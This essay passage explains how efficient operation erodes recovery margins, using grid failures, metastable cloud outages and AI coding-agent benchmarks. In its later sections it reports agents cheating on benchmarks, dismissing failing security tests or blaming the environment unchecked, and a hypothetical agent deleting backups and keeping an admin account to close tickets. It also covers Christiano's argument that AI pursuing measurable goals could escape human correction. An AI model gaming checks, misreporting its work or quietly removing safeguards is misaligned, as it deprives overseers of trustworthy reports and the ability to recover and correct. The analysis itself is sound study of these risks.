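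CNMC has opened 56 proceedings, according to Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations*. In three of them, it alleges very serious breaches, one by Red Eléctrica and two by companies that run nuclear plants. The nuclear industry association replied that the cases against its members are unrelated to the blackout. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 CNMC was preparing its first fines, for minor infringements with a maximum of €600,000, and that it plans to leave Red Eléctrica's case until last. Irigoyen's *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* (2026) reports that Repsol, an oil and power company, is suing the three companies for €120 million.

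### Transformers that restore the local voltage

Grids can also collapse because voltage is too low, and a controller that works well can use up the remaining margin. Transformers between the transmission grid and local networks have tap changers, which keep the local voltage on target by adjusting the ratio between the two voltages. They ignore small errors and wait before acting to avoid needless switching. Bialek lists these delays among the reasons Spain responded slowly to the rising voltage. When a grid's voltage is too low, the problem begins after the tap changer acts.

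Suppose a power station supplies a town through two lines and a transformer, and one line fails. The voltage falls everywhere, so the town's heaters and lamps draw less power, which relieves the remaining line. The transformer's tap changer then restores the town's voltage. Demand returns to normal, so the line carries more current and the transmission voltage falls further.

In a small model, the power station holds its voltage at 1 and the town behaves like a fixed resistance of 1, with all quantities given as fractions of their normal values. Losing a line raises the reactance X between the station and the town from 0.30 to 0.45.

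| | Local voltage | Transmission voltage | Current in the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the line fails | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Just after it fails | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After the tap changer acts | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

If n is the transmission voltage divided by the local voltage, the town looks like a resistance of n² from the transmission side, and

local voltage = n / √(n⁴ + X²).

The tap changer raises the local voltage by lowering n, but only until n² = X, where the voltage peaks at 1/√(2X). It can therefore reach the target of 1 only if X is at most 0.5. The loss of the line has cut the margin from 0.20 to 0.05, though the town's voltage is the same as before.

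If another failure raises X to 0.55, the local voltage can reach at most 0.95. The tap changer measures a voltage below its target, so it keeps lowering n. Once n² is below X, every step lowers both voltages. Real tap changers may reach the end of their range before this point, but generators can also run out of reactive power, which brings the collapse closer.

An operator can detect the problem early from the tap position, which shows control effort, and from the transmission voltage. One remedy is to block the tap changer, which in the example would leave the town at 0.94 and reduce its demand by about 11%. Customers would get a lower voltage, and demand would fall less if much of it came from electronics that draw the same power at any voltage.

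### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres protect their computers from voltage dips by switching to batteries or generators. One data centre can do this without affecting the grid, but a region full of them can remove a large share of demand at once.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Automatic switches disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection handled every one correctly.

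Many data centres in the area counted the dips. Typically, three dips within a minute would switch a data centre to its backup supply until staff reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW. The reconnection attempts and the counting rule were both sensible precautions, but together they turned a fault on one line into a loss of demand equal to the output of a large power station.

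A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when part of a 230 kV line in northern Virginia came loose. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented the preliminary findings to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. Data centres first removed 2,970 MW of demand. With less power flowing through the lines, the voltage rose, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. As in Spain, disconnections raised the voltage, which caused more disconnections, although in Virginia the lost megawatts were demand.

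Neither event caused a blackout. The frequency rose from 60 Hz to only 60.047 Hz in 2024 and to 60.092 Hz in 2026. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes in 2026, well under the 30 allowed, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitors. The events show that data centres can disconnect at the same time, but not that the grid was close to collapse. The trend is more worrying, since the largest loss more than doubled in two years and data centres now make up about 27% of peak demand in that part of Virginia.

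For the owners, the protection worked, because the computers kept running. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks the settings are too sensitive and that data centres should stay connected during faults that the grid clears normally. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose inverters used to disconnect during minor disturbances. It adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

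In 2025, NERC asked grid companies to report by January 2026 how they handle large users of this kind. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. Under NERC's draft rules, owners of sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above would have to register. The first standards will cover connection requirements and the data that grid planners need to model these sites. They will not require data centres to stay connected through a voltage dip. PJM expects a rule requiring that in 2027.

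## Efficient operation that removes the ability to recover

Like Spain's grid operator, most organisations are under pressure to keep costs down. Spare capacity costs money every day but is rarely needed, so a manager who trims it usually saves money without missing a target. Engineers can describe the consequences most exactly in cloud computing, where they can estimate the load at which a service can no longer recover from a short disturbance.

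### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, a workload that staff cannot sustain, and the edge of safe performance. Managers cut costs to stay clear of financial failure, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to move operations towards the edge of safe performance. In a system with several layers of protection, people may not notice how close they are, because removing one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

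The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed this idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He argues that an organisation moves in small steps that seem reasonable at the time, and each step that causes no trouble becomes the starting point for the next. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The threads of a screw mechanism that adjusts the tail had worn away for lack of grease. When the aircraft type was new, the manufacturer recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996, after several extensions, the airline greased it about every 2,550 hours.

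Histories like this show that a margin can shrink gradually while daily operations look normal. But researchers pick them because an accident happened, and airlines have extended many maintenance intervals without a crash. Anyone who knows the outcome can also find earlier decisions that seem to lead to it. In experiments from the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew an outcome judged it to have been more likely than people who did not. A fair test of drift would measure margins over time in many organisations, including those that never had an accident.

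Software gives better evidence for the mechanism, because engineers can work out how a change affects the margin before anything goes wrong. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), connects Rasmussen's work to retries, which are automatic second attempts at a failed request. Brooker describes a team that reviews its error rate every week. Adding retries lowers that rate, since a second attempt often succeeds. But it can also make the service more fragile, because retries multiply the traffic during an outage, when the service can least handle it.

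### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three states of a computer service. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the service to recover by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the service handles its normal load well, but a large enough trigger can push it into the third state, metastable failure. A feedback loop then keeps the service overloaded and doing little useful work, even after the trigger has gone. A vulnerable service is in a latent hazard state if such a trigger is plausible and nobody could cut the load in time.

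A cache shows how efficiency creates this state. It keeps copies of recent answers so that the database does not have to look them up again. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests per second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, only one in ten reaches the database, so the service can handle 3,000 per second. Users get quick answers, errors are rare, and the company pays for one database instead of ten.

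Suppose a cache server restarts and the hit rate, the share of requests the cache can answer, falls to 80%. The database now receives 600 requests per second, twice what it can handle. Its queue grows until answers arrive after the timeout, which is how long the application waits before giving up and trying again. If the application retries each request up to three times, the 600 requests per second can become 2,400. The database works at full speed, but mostly on requests that have already timed out.

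Restoring the hit rate to 90% would not necessarily end the overload, since 300 requests per second, each retried three times, can still produce 1,200. The hit rate may not recover either, because the application caches an answer only if it arrives before the timeout.

Huang and colleagues prove a condition under which a service is certain to recover:

normal load < normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity).

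Losing the whole cache cuts capacity from 3,000 to 300 requests per second, and three retries can multiply the load by 4, so recovery is certain only below 300 / 4 = 75 requests per second. This is a worst-case bound, and a real service would often recover from higher loads. But a company that insisted on certain recovery would have to use less than 2.5% of its capacity, which helps explain why companies run their services in the vulnerable state.

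A better cache lets a service handle more traffic, but if the service uses all of this extra capacity, it can tolerate only a smaller drop in the hit rate.

| Normal hit rate | Most traffic the service can handle | Hit rate at which the database receives twice its capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,500 per second | 60% |
| 90% | 3,000 per second | 80% |
| 95% | 6,000 per second | 90% |
| 99% | 30,000 per second | 98% |

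The danger comes from using a better cache to take on more traffic, not from the cache itself. In tests on a small web application, Huang and colleagues found that a service with a hit rate of about 95% was less vulnerable than one with about 80% at the same traffic. A few popular items accounted for most requests to the service with the higher hit rate, so its cache refilled more easily.

A very small difference in conditions can decide whether a system recovers or fails. Huang and colleagues also ran a database on three servers, with a 3 s timeout and up to four retries, and briefly took away most of the main server's processing power.

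| Normal load | Processing power removed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 per second | 78% | 10 s | Recovered |
| 6,200 per second | 80% | 10 s | Did not recover |
| 6,200 per second | 80% | 9 s | Recovered |
| 4,200 per second | 80% | 10 s | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients sent about 20,000 requests per second, and the database completed only about 600. If the same disturbance had been one second shorter, the service would have ended up working normally. A service that has survived many slowdowns may therefore still fail after a slightly longer one.

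### How often this happens

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies to find out how common these failures are. They looked for a temporary trigger, a process that amplified the overload and kept it going, and typical remedies such as load shedding (deliberately refusing some requests). They found 21 cases and added one from Twitter, where some of the researchers worked, making 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were failures of this kind.

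The reports varied in detail, and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as plausible rather than clear. Companies mainly publish reports about serious outages, so the study cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary services. Among reported incidents, these failures are rare but make up a substantial share of the worst ones. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

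Retries sustained the outage in more than half of the public cases. About 45% of the triggers involved engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration, or undiscovered bugs. About 35% of the incidents involved a sudden rise in load, and many had more than one trigger. So although a service can become vulnerable with every part working, an ordinary error often brings it down. Correcting the error may not end the outage, and in over half of the cases operators had to reduce the load. They could not easily tell how much to reduce it without understanding the feedback loop.

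Some repairs made later failures worse. After an outage at Spotify in 2013, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to help diagnose the problem. In the next outage, the logging increased the work needed to process each failed request, which caused more requests to fail. After a 2014 outage of SimpleDB, an AWS database, engineers decided that its servers should keep retrying a central service instead of stopping. About a year later, persistent retries brought down DynamoDB, another AWS database. These cases support part of Dekker's account, since each change was a sensible response to what engineers had just seen. They also show that a margin can shrink without any pressure to save money.

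A more recent AWS outage followed the same pattern. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that DynamoDB returned errors from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 until 2:40 a.m. An automated clean-up had deleted the database's address records, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, had problems for about 12 more hours. The program that manages EC2's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them during the outage. When it tried to renew all the leases, the renewals timed out and went back into the queue.

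Autoscaling, which automatically adds servers as load rises, can help a service recover only if it measures the resource that is running out. The code-hosting site GitHub had an outage of almost eight hours on 17 August 2026. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that, during a new peak in traffic, a helper program running alongside a service reached its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaling policy tracked the service but not the helper's limits, so it failed to add capacity correctly, and the overload spread to the load balancers that distribute traffic. GitHub called the policy misconfigured, so this was a mistake in the controller's design. Hochstein treats the outage as a case of saturation, and GitHub's explanation does not establish that the overload sustained itself.

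### Finding the boundary before an outage

Engineers could look for the boundary by overloading a real service, but each test takes hours or more, and there are too many combinations of queue length, timeout and retry limit to try. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools, built with AWS, that starts with quick approximations and ends with the real service.

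| Tool | What it represents | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Queue model | The number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to retry | Seconds |
| Simulator | Every request, timeout and retry | Minutes |
| Emulator | Real cloud infrastructure, with servers that wait instead of doing work | Hours |
| Stress test | The real service | Hours or more |

Each tool narrows the settings engineers need to try in the next one, and the more realistic results help them correct the simpler models.

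The main example is a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In the simulator, the load rises to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the service is still failing when the simulation ends 30 minutes later, but it recovers if the queue can hold only 35.

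Waiting time explains most of the difference. The server handles 10 requests per second, so a request that joins a full queue of 150 waits about 15 s, but the client gives up after 5 s. Each client request can then produce six attempts, or 30 per second in total, which keeps the queue full. A request that joins a queue of 35 waits at most about 3.5 s, so the server answers every request it accepts before the client gives up. By this arithmetic, the tipping point should be near 50 requests, where the wait equals the timeout. The queue model puts it at about 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 more waiting to retry.

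The longer queue turns away fewer requests during a short burst, which might make it look safer. The server was running at only half its capacity before the surge, so a moderate load is not enough to make a service stable.

The emulator reproduced the failure with the longer queue, although retries made up a 20% larger share of requests than in the simulator. Isaacs and colleagues do not report a stress test on a real service, and they acknowledge that the other tools have little practical value until such a test confirms their predictions. They have begun using the tools to advise teams that run AWS services. The evidence published so far shows that the method can find dangerous settings in a simple service, but it does not establish how many outages the method prevents.

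The same approach can help operators choose how much load to shed. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, model a similar server with a normal load of 9.5 requests per second and up to three retries. Ten minutes after a 200-second surge, the server was still overloaded. Limiting clients to 8 requests per second let it recover quickly. The worst-case condition from Huang and colleagues would require a cut to 2.5 requests per second, so modeling the particular service can help operators avoid turning away far more customers than necessary. Without retries, the server would recover by itself whenever the load was below its capacity.

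### Components that keep one another from recovering

Some metastable failures don't look like overloads. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace metastable failures to how components interact. Each component can return to its own good state if the others behave well, but its attempts to do so can push another component away from its good state. They call a cycle of these effects a metastable fault and prove that a metastable failure requires one. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) had already proved, in a simpler model, that some feedback loop is necessary.

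A cycle does not always cause a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components act. A server can recover from a retry storm if it handles new requests before retries, or if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. Both remedies give the server time to answer requests that people still care about, without adding more servers.

One case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Active servers sent it regular signals, and if one went silent, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were too overloaded to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep too. Servers went to sleep almost at once but took longer to wake, which left even fewer to share the load, and the newly woken ones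 soon missed their signals as well. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones were available again.

The manager's rule works well when a silent server has crashed, but makes things worse when the server is overloaded. Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager to delay each sleep command until after the replacements are awake. The delay must be longer than the time a server needs to wake plus the time the manager waits for a signal. They prove that this version always recovers once the crashes stop. The proof assumes that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active, but real servers may take some time to do so.

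Some feedback cycles are hard to anticipate because they involve something designers do not usually model, such as temperature. In one cited incident, an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, and a temperature controller put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. Engineers who checked only the software's messages and queues would not have seen that the two components affected each other through temperature.

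### Whether a thin margin is worth the risk

Charapko (2024), in *It is OK to be Metastable*, argues against always keeping services in the stable state to avoid metastable failures. The talk gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 750, but is stable only up to 500. Staying in the stable state is sometimes impossible, and otherwise it requires a lot of expensive capacity that sits idle most of the time. Charapko recommends accepting the vulnerable state and managing the risk by learning how systems and workloads behave, designing systems to withstand common triggers, and shedding load to protect the weakest components.

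A rough calculation can test this argument. If the stable limit remains at half of capacity, serving 750 requests per second safely requires a capacity of 1,500, or 50% more servers. The extra servers pay for themselves if

0.5 × yearly server bill < outages prevented per year × loss per outage.

Estimates of what outages cost vary widely. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports New Relic's estimate of $1.85 million per hour for high-impact outages, while *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) reports Splunk's estimate of about $900,000 per hour. Both companies sell monitoring software, so they benefit if outages look expensive. In an Uptime Institute survey, also reported by Haranas, only 57% of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000 in total.

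The table assumes that the extra servers would prevent one six-hour outage every five years.

| Assumed loss | Loss per outage | Average loss per year | Extra servers pay if the current yearly bill is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.85 million per hour | $11.1 million | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| $900,000 per hour | $5.4 million | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| $100,000 in total | $100,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

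For a service that spends $20 million a year on servers, the extra capacity would cost $10 million a year. At the two hourly rates, that capacity would have to prevent a six-hour outage every 6 to 13 months to be worth buying. If the company instead spent $500,000 a year on modelling, testing and load shedding, and this prevented half of the outages, it would avoid losses of about $540,000 a year at the lower hourly rate and $1.1 million at the higher one, so it would at least break even. Charapko's argument therefore holds for large services with rare outages. A small service may do better to buy spare servers, which could cost less than the engineers' time.

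The calculation leaves out other people's losses, so a provider that relies on it will choose a smaller margin than its customers would want. An AWS outage in December 2021, for example, disrupted airlines, payment systems and home appliances. The calculation also depends on how often outages occur, which is hard to estimate because they are rare. Huang and colleagues describe the choice of how much vulnerability to accept as "a best guess".

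The margin can also shrink after the company has made its choice. At 750 requests per second, Charapko's example service becomes overloaded if it receives another 250. If traffic grows to 900 and the company adds no servers, another 100 are enough. Meanwhile, the server cost per request falls by 17%, and the error rate may not change. To manage the risk, the company therefore has to recalculate the margin as traffic grows, even when costs are falling and errors are not rising.

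## AI agents that finish their tasks and leave the system fragile

AI agents now write and maintain much of the software behind services like these. An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code until it considers its task finished. Its target is to finish the task, which companies usually check with tests that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The tracking error is the number of failing tests. When it reaches zero, someone closes the ticket, the written request for the work.

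Agents have become very good at reaching this target. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1* (2026) has agents build web applications from scratch and scores how well the applications do what the user asked for. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026.

These tests don't check much of the system's state after the agent finishes. New code can work perfectly and still let an attacker in. The agent may keep permissions it needed only once, delete backups to free space, or write code too tangled to repair quickly in an emergency. None of these changes makes a functional test fail, but each makes some trigger more harmful or harder to recover from.

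### One task, ten successful runs

In a hypothetical online shop, a storage server holds logs, customer files and nightly copies of the order database. Whenever the disk is more than 80% full, an agent gets a ticket to bring usage below 80% and keep all tests passing. The agent succeeds ten times in a row.

The trigger in this example is a faulty update that silently corrupts orders. The staff notice the corruption after five days, so they need a copy at least five days old to repair the damage. The margin is therefore the age of the oldest copy minus five days.

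| Run | What the agent does | What it leaves behind | Oldest copy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compresses old logs | Slower log searches | 30 days | 25 days |
| 2 | Deletes logs older than a month | No record of earlier break-ins | 30 days | 25 days |
| 3 | Asks for an administrator account to remove another program's files | An account that can delete anything | 30 days | 25 days |
| 4 | Keeps 14 nightly copies instead of 30 | Fewer copies | 14 days | 9 days |
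| 5 | Writes a nightly clean-up script | 300 lines of code that no employee has read | 14 days | 9 days |
| 6 | Moves customer files to online storage | A link that opens them without a password | 14 days | 9 days |
| 7 | Keeps 7 copies | Fewer copies | 7 days | 2 days |
| 8 | Adds special cases to the script | 700 lines of code that no employee has read | 7 days | 2 days |
| 9 | Keeps 3 copies | Only copies that would already contain the damage | 3 days | −2 days |
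| 10 | Stops the monthly practice restore, which needs free space | Nobody knows whether the copies work | 3 days | −2 days |

After every run the disk is below 80% full and the tests pass, but from run 9 onwards the shop is in a latent hazard state. After run 4, the shop could still have recovered from the faulty update. A manager who reviewed the runs one at a time might nevertheless have worried more about run 4, which removed 16 copies, than about run 9, which removed four.

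The shop can close the administrator account in a minute, but it cannot bring back deleted copies. Even if it went back to keeping 30, it would take two days for the oldest to be five days old again. A better ticket could have required at least 14 copies, or the designers could have penalised the agent for side effects. Requiring a minimum number of copies would not have prevented the open link in run 6, because nobody had thought to mention passwords.

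### Code that works but is not secure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often working code from AI agents has security holes. Vibe coding means telling an agent what software should do and accepting its code with little review. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that human programmers wrote with a security hole, which they later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature and asked agents to write it again from a description that did not mention the hole.

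They then ran two sets of tests, one for function and one for security. The original vulnerable code passes only the functional tests, while the repaired code passes both sets. Among 12 combinations of model and agent program, Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent wrote working code most often, for 57.0% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security vulnerability.

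An AI agent wrote a password check for Django, a popular web framework, that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The check gave the right answer every time, but an attacker could measure the response times and work out which usernames existed.

Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, has run newer models on tasks from SusVibes, telling them only to follow good security practice. The first two rows below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the others come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

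| Agent program and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Working but insecure, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% | 48 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% | 61 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% | 41 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | 41 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% | 48 |
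| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 50 |

The share of working code that is secure has tripled as models have improved. But better models also finish more tasks, so the number of working but insecure solutions has hardly changed (48 per 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 50 with Fable 5.1). A company that accepted everything that passed the tests would get about as many insecure features as before, along with many more secure ones. The two newest models did no better than Opus 5 on the secure share.

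The program that runs the model also affects its scores. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) ran Fable 5 in Cursor instead of Claude Code, and the model scored 72.6% for function and 29% for security.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a newer and broader benchmark, shows the same pattern. It makes three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Six models wrote working code for 74 to 91% of the 450 tasks. The highest share of tasks with code that both worked and was secure was 25.1%, by Claude Fable 5. Some of the researchers belong to the team that develops Qwen, which was one of the models tested and also helped write the tasks and tests. Qwen ranked in the middle.

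In one of these tasks, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi had used a file reader's default mode, which creates program objects according to instructions hidden in the file. Two other models used the reader's safe mode and passed all the tests.

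Agents did best where security is part of ordinary careful programming. The six models together wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts at tasks about memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, but in 0.7% of attempts at tasks about exposing private information. A programmer can tell from the code how long a list is, but someone has to decide and specify which data a user may see, and the task descriptions left that out.

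These benchmarks cannot show that agents write less secure code than people. For SusVibes, the researchers chose only tasks in which human programmers had got security wrong, which also means the scores probably overstate how often agents' code is insecure in ordinary work. A failed security test does not prove that the whole system is in a latent hazard state, since a firewall or an alert operator might stop the attack.

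### Whether prompts and reviews help

Asking for secure code can help a lot. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
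| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, much of the gap came from the user's request rather than the model's ability. Even with the reminder, most tasks were still insecure, and the reminder hardly helped with private information.

Zhao and colleagues got weaker results from more detailed hints. When Claude 4 Sonnet first had to list the likely types of weakness, its security score rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its functional score fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Compared with the same baselines, telling it the exact type raised the security score to 15.1% and lowered the functional score to 55.4%. The two studies differed in ways that make their results less contradictory. Zhao and colleagues used an older model, and their main test already included a general security reminder, so the hints could only add to the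 reminder's effect.

A second agent could review the first one's code. In Wu and colleagues' results, the best single model solved 25% of the tasks securely, while 44% were solved securely by at least one of the six models, so different models avoid different mistakes. But a reviewer would have to recognise the secure version. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of 353 tasks in which agents must find and repair security holes, no combination of model and agent program fully succeeded more than 30% of the time. Many did part of the job, and the best average score was 76 out of 100.

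Human review is expensive at this scale. Fable 5.1's run cost $672 and produced 156 working patches, 67 of them secure. Haynes assumes that an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to check each patch, so reviewing all 156 would cost $7,800. Endor Labs sells tools that would reduce this work, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but even at ten minutes per patch the review would cost almost four times as much as the agent.

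Reviewers also miss things. If they caught four-fifths of the 89 insecure patches and approved all the secure ones, about 18 insecure patches would get through, making up one in five approved patches. Human review is a useful backup, but its reliability depends on how carefully people read code that already works, much as partial automation in cars depends on drivers paying attention when they rarely have to intervene.

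Veracode, another security company, reports less progress in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*. It has tested more than 100 models over four years and found an average security pass rate of 56%, with no improvement. The best model in its latest set, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. The average includes weak models, so it can stay flat while the leading ones improve. But it may be the better guide for the many companies that use cheaper models.

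### Code that becomes harder to change

Tangled code may work well today, but when something breaks, engineers need longer to find the cause and are more likely to break something else while fixing it.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied how this builds up. The researchers gave 15 models 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and had to extend its own earlier code with no memory of writing it. The researchers checked the result with hidden tests and measured the quality of the code separately.

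One of their measures, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complicated functions. They calculate each function's weight as

number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 200. Ten small functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each have a combined weight of 160. A program made of all eleven would have an erosion of 200/360, or 56%.

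Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The average number of complicated functions grew from about 4 to 24, and in one run by Claude Opus 4.7 the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for 473 human-run Python projects. Erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects, and more slowly. These rates are hard to compare because a stage in the benchmark may involve more or less work than the interval between two versions of a real project.

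SlopCodeBench is an imperfect example of a target met at the cost of a hidden margin. The best agent in the study, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the stages, partly because an early mistake can make every later stage fail. The code became more tangled and less correct at the same time. The study also did not measure how long a person would take to understand or repair the code.

Instructions to avoid bloated and overcomplicated code helped at the start but usually did not stop the code from deteriorating. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 these instructions, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But it then passed all the tests at only 9.2% of the stages, and its code still got worse from stage to stage. GPT-5.4 was the exception, and its code improved over the course of a problem under the same instructions.

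Newer models still have the problem. According to Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the current leaderboard for the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passes all the tests at 16.3% of the stages, with an erosion of 0.56, and Fable 5.1 does so at 13.3% of the stages, with an erosion of 0.47. The leaderboard also shows how a buyer who chooses a model by price and test results could end up with worse code.

| Claude Opus 5.5 | Stages with all tests passed | Cost per stage | Erosion |
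|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 14.3% | $0.99 | 0.70 |
| Very high effort | 12.8% | $4.17 | 0.50 |

The cheaper setting looks better on both of the figures that most buyers would check.

Another benchmark scores the same tasks with and without counting code quality. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of 95 tasks, but it passed them, avoided bloat and followed the project's own conventions on only 34.7%. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* lists the newer Opus 5.5 at 39.3% on the stricter score. Two language models rate the code quality, so this score depends on their judgment, although Snorkel AI reports that they agree well with human experts.

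None of these benchmarks measures leftover permissions or deleted copies of data, so the evidence is much stronger for insecure and tangled code than for the other changes in the shop example.

### Cheating, misreporting and disobedience

An agent can also pass its tests by cheating, claim to have done work it did not do, or go beyond its instructions. These are errors or misbehaviour and need different remedies, such as tests that are harder to game, audits of what the agent did, and limits on its access. In the shop example, the agent did what the ticket asked and broke no rule. If the ticket had told it to leave the copies alone, the agent would have been disobeying instructions in run 4.

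Endor Labs excludes cheating from its published benchmark scores (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). It counts an agent as cheating if the agent finds the known repair online or in the project's history, or reproduces it from training data. It found 17 such cases for Fable 5.1 and 38 for Opus 5. Including them would raise Opus 5's functional score from 73.7% to 92.2% and its security score from 32.4% to 46.4%. The secure share of its working code would rise from 44% to 50%, and Fable 5.1's from 43% to 44%. Either way, both agents leave security holes in about half or more of their working code.

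Some failures are harder to classify because the agent finished despite signs that its work might be faulty. This is closer to negligence than to missing a requirement that nobody had mentioned. Wu and colleagues had security experts examine 20 failed attempts by each model. When Kimi K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict and left the code unchanged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often attributed problems to its computing environment without running the project's build scripts to check.

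### Arguments about whole societies

Some researchers argue that the same thing could happen to whole societies, with AI systems meeting the targets people set while people lose the ability to correct those systems. These arguments are about the future, and nobody has measured the process the way the benchmarks measure code.

In *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Police can count reported crimes, for example, but cannot easily tell how many crimes they prevented. Machine learning is much better at pursuing easily measured goals because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well. Christiano expects companies and governments to use it for more and more decisions. Reported crime might then fall because people find it harder to complain. At first, people would notice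 such problems and choose better measures. Eventually, the systems would become too complex for people to correct without AI, which would itself be pursuing something easy to measure. People would be getting richer for a while, so they might never agree that something had gone wrong.

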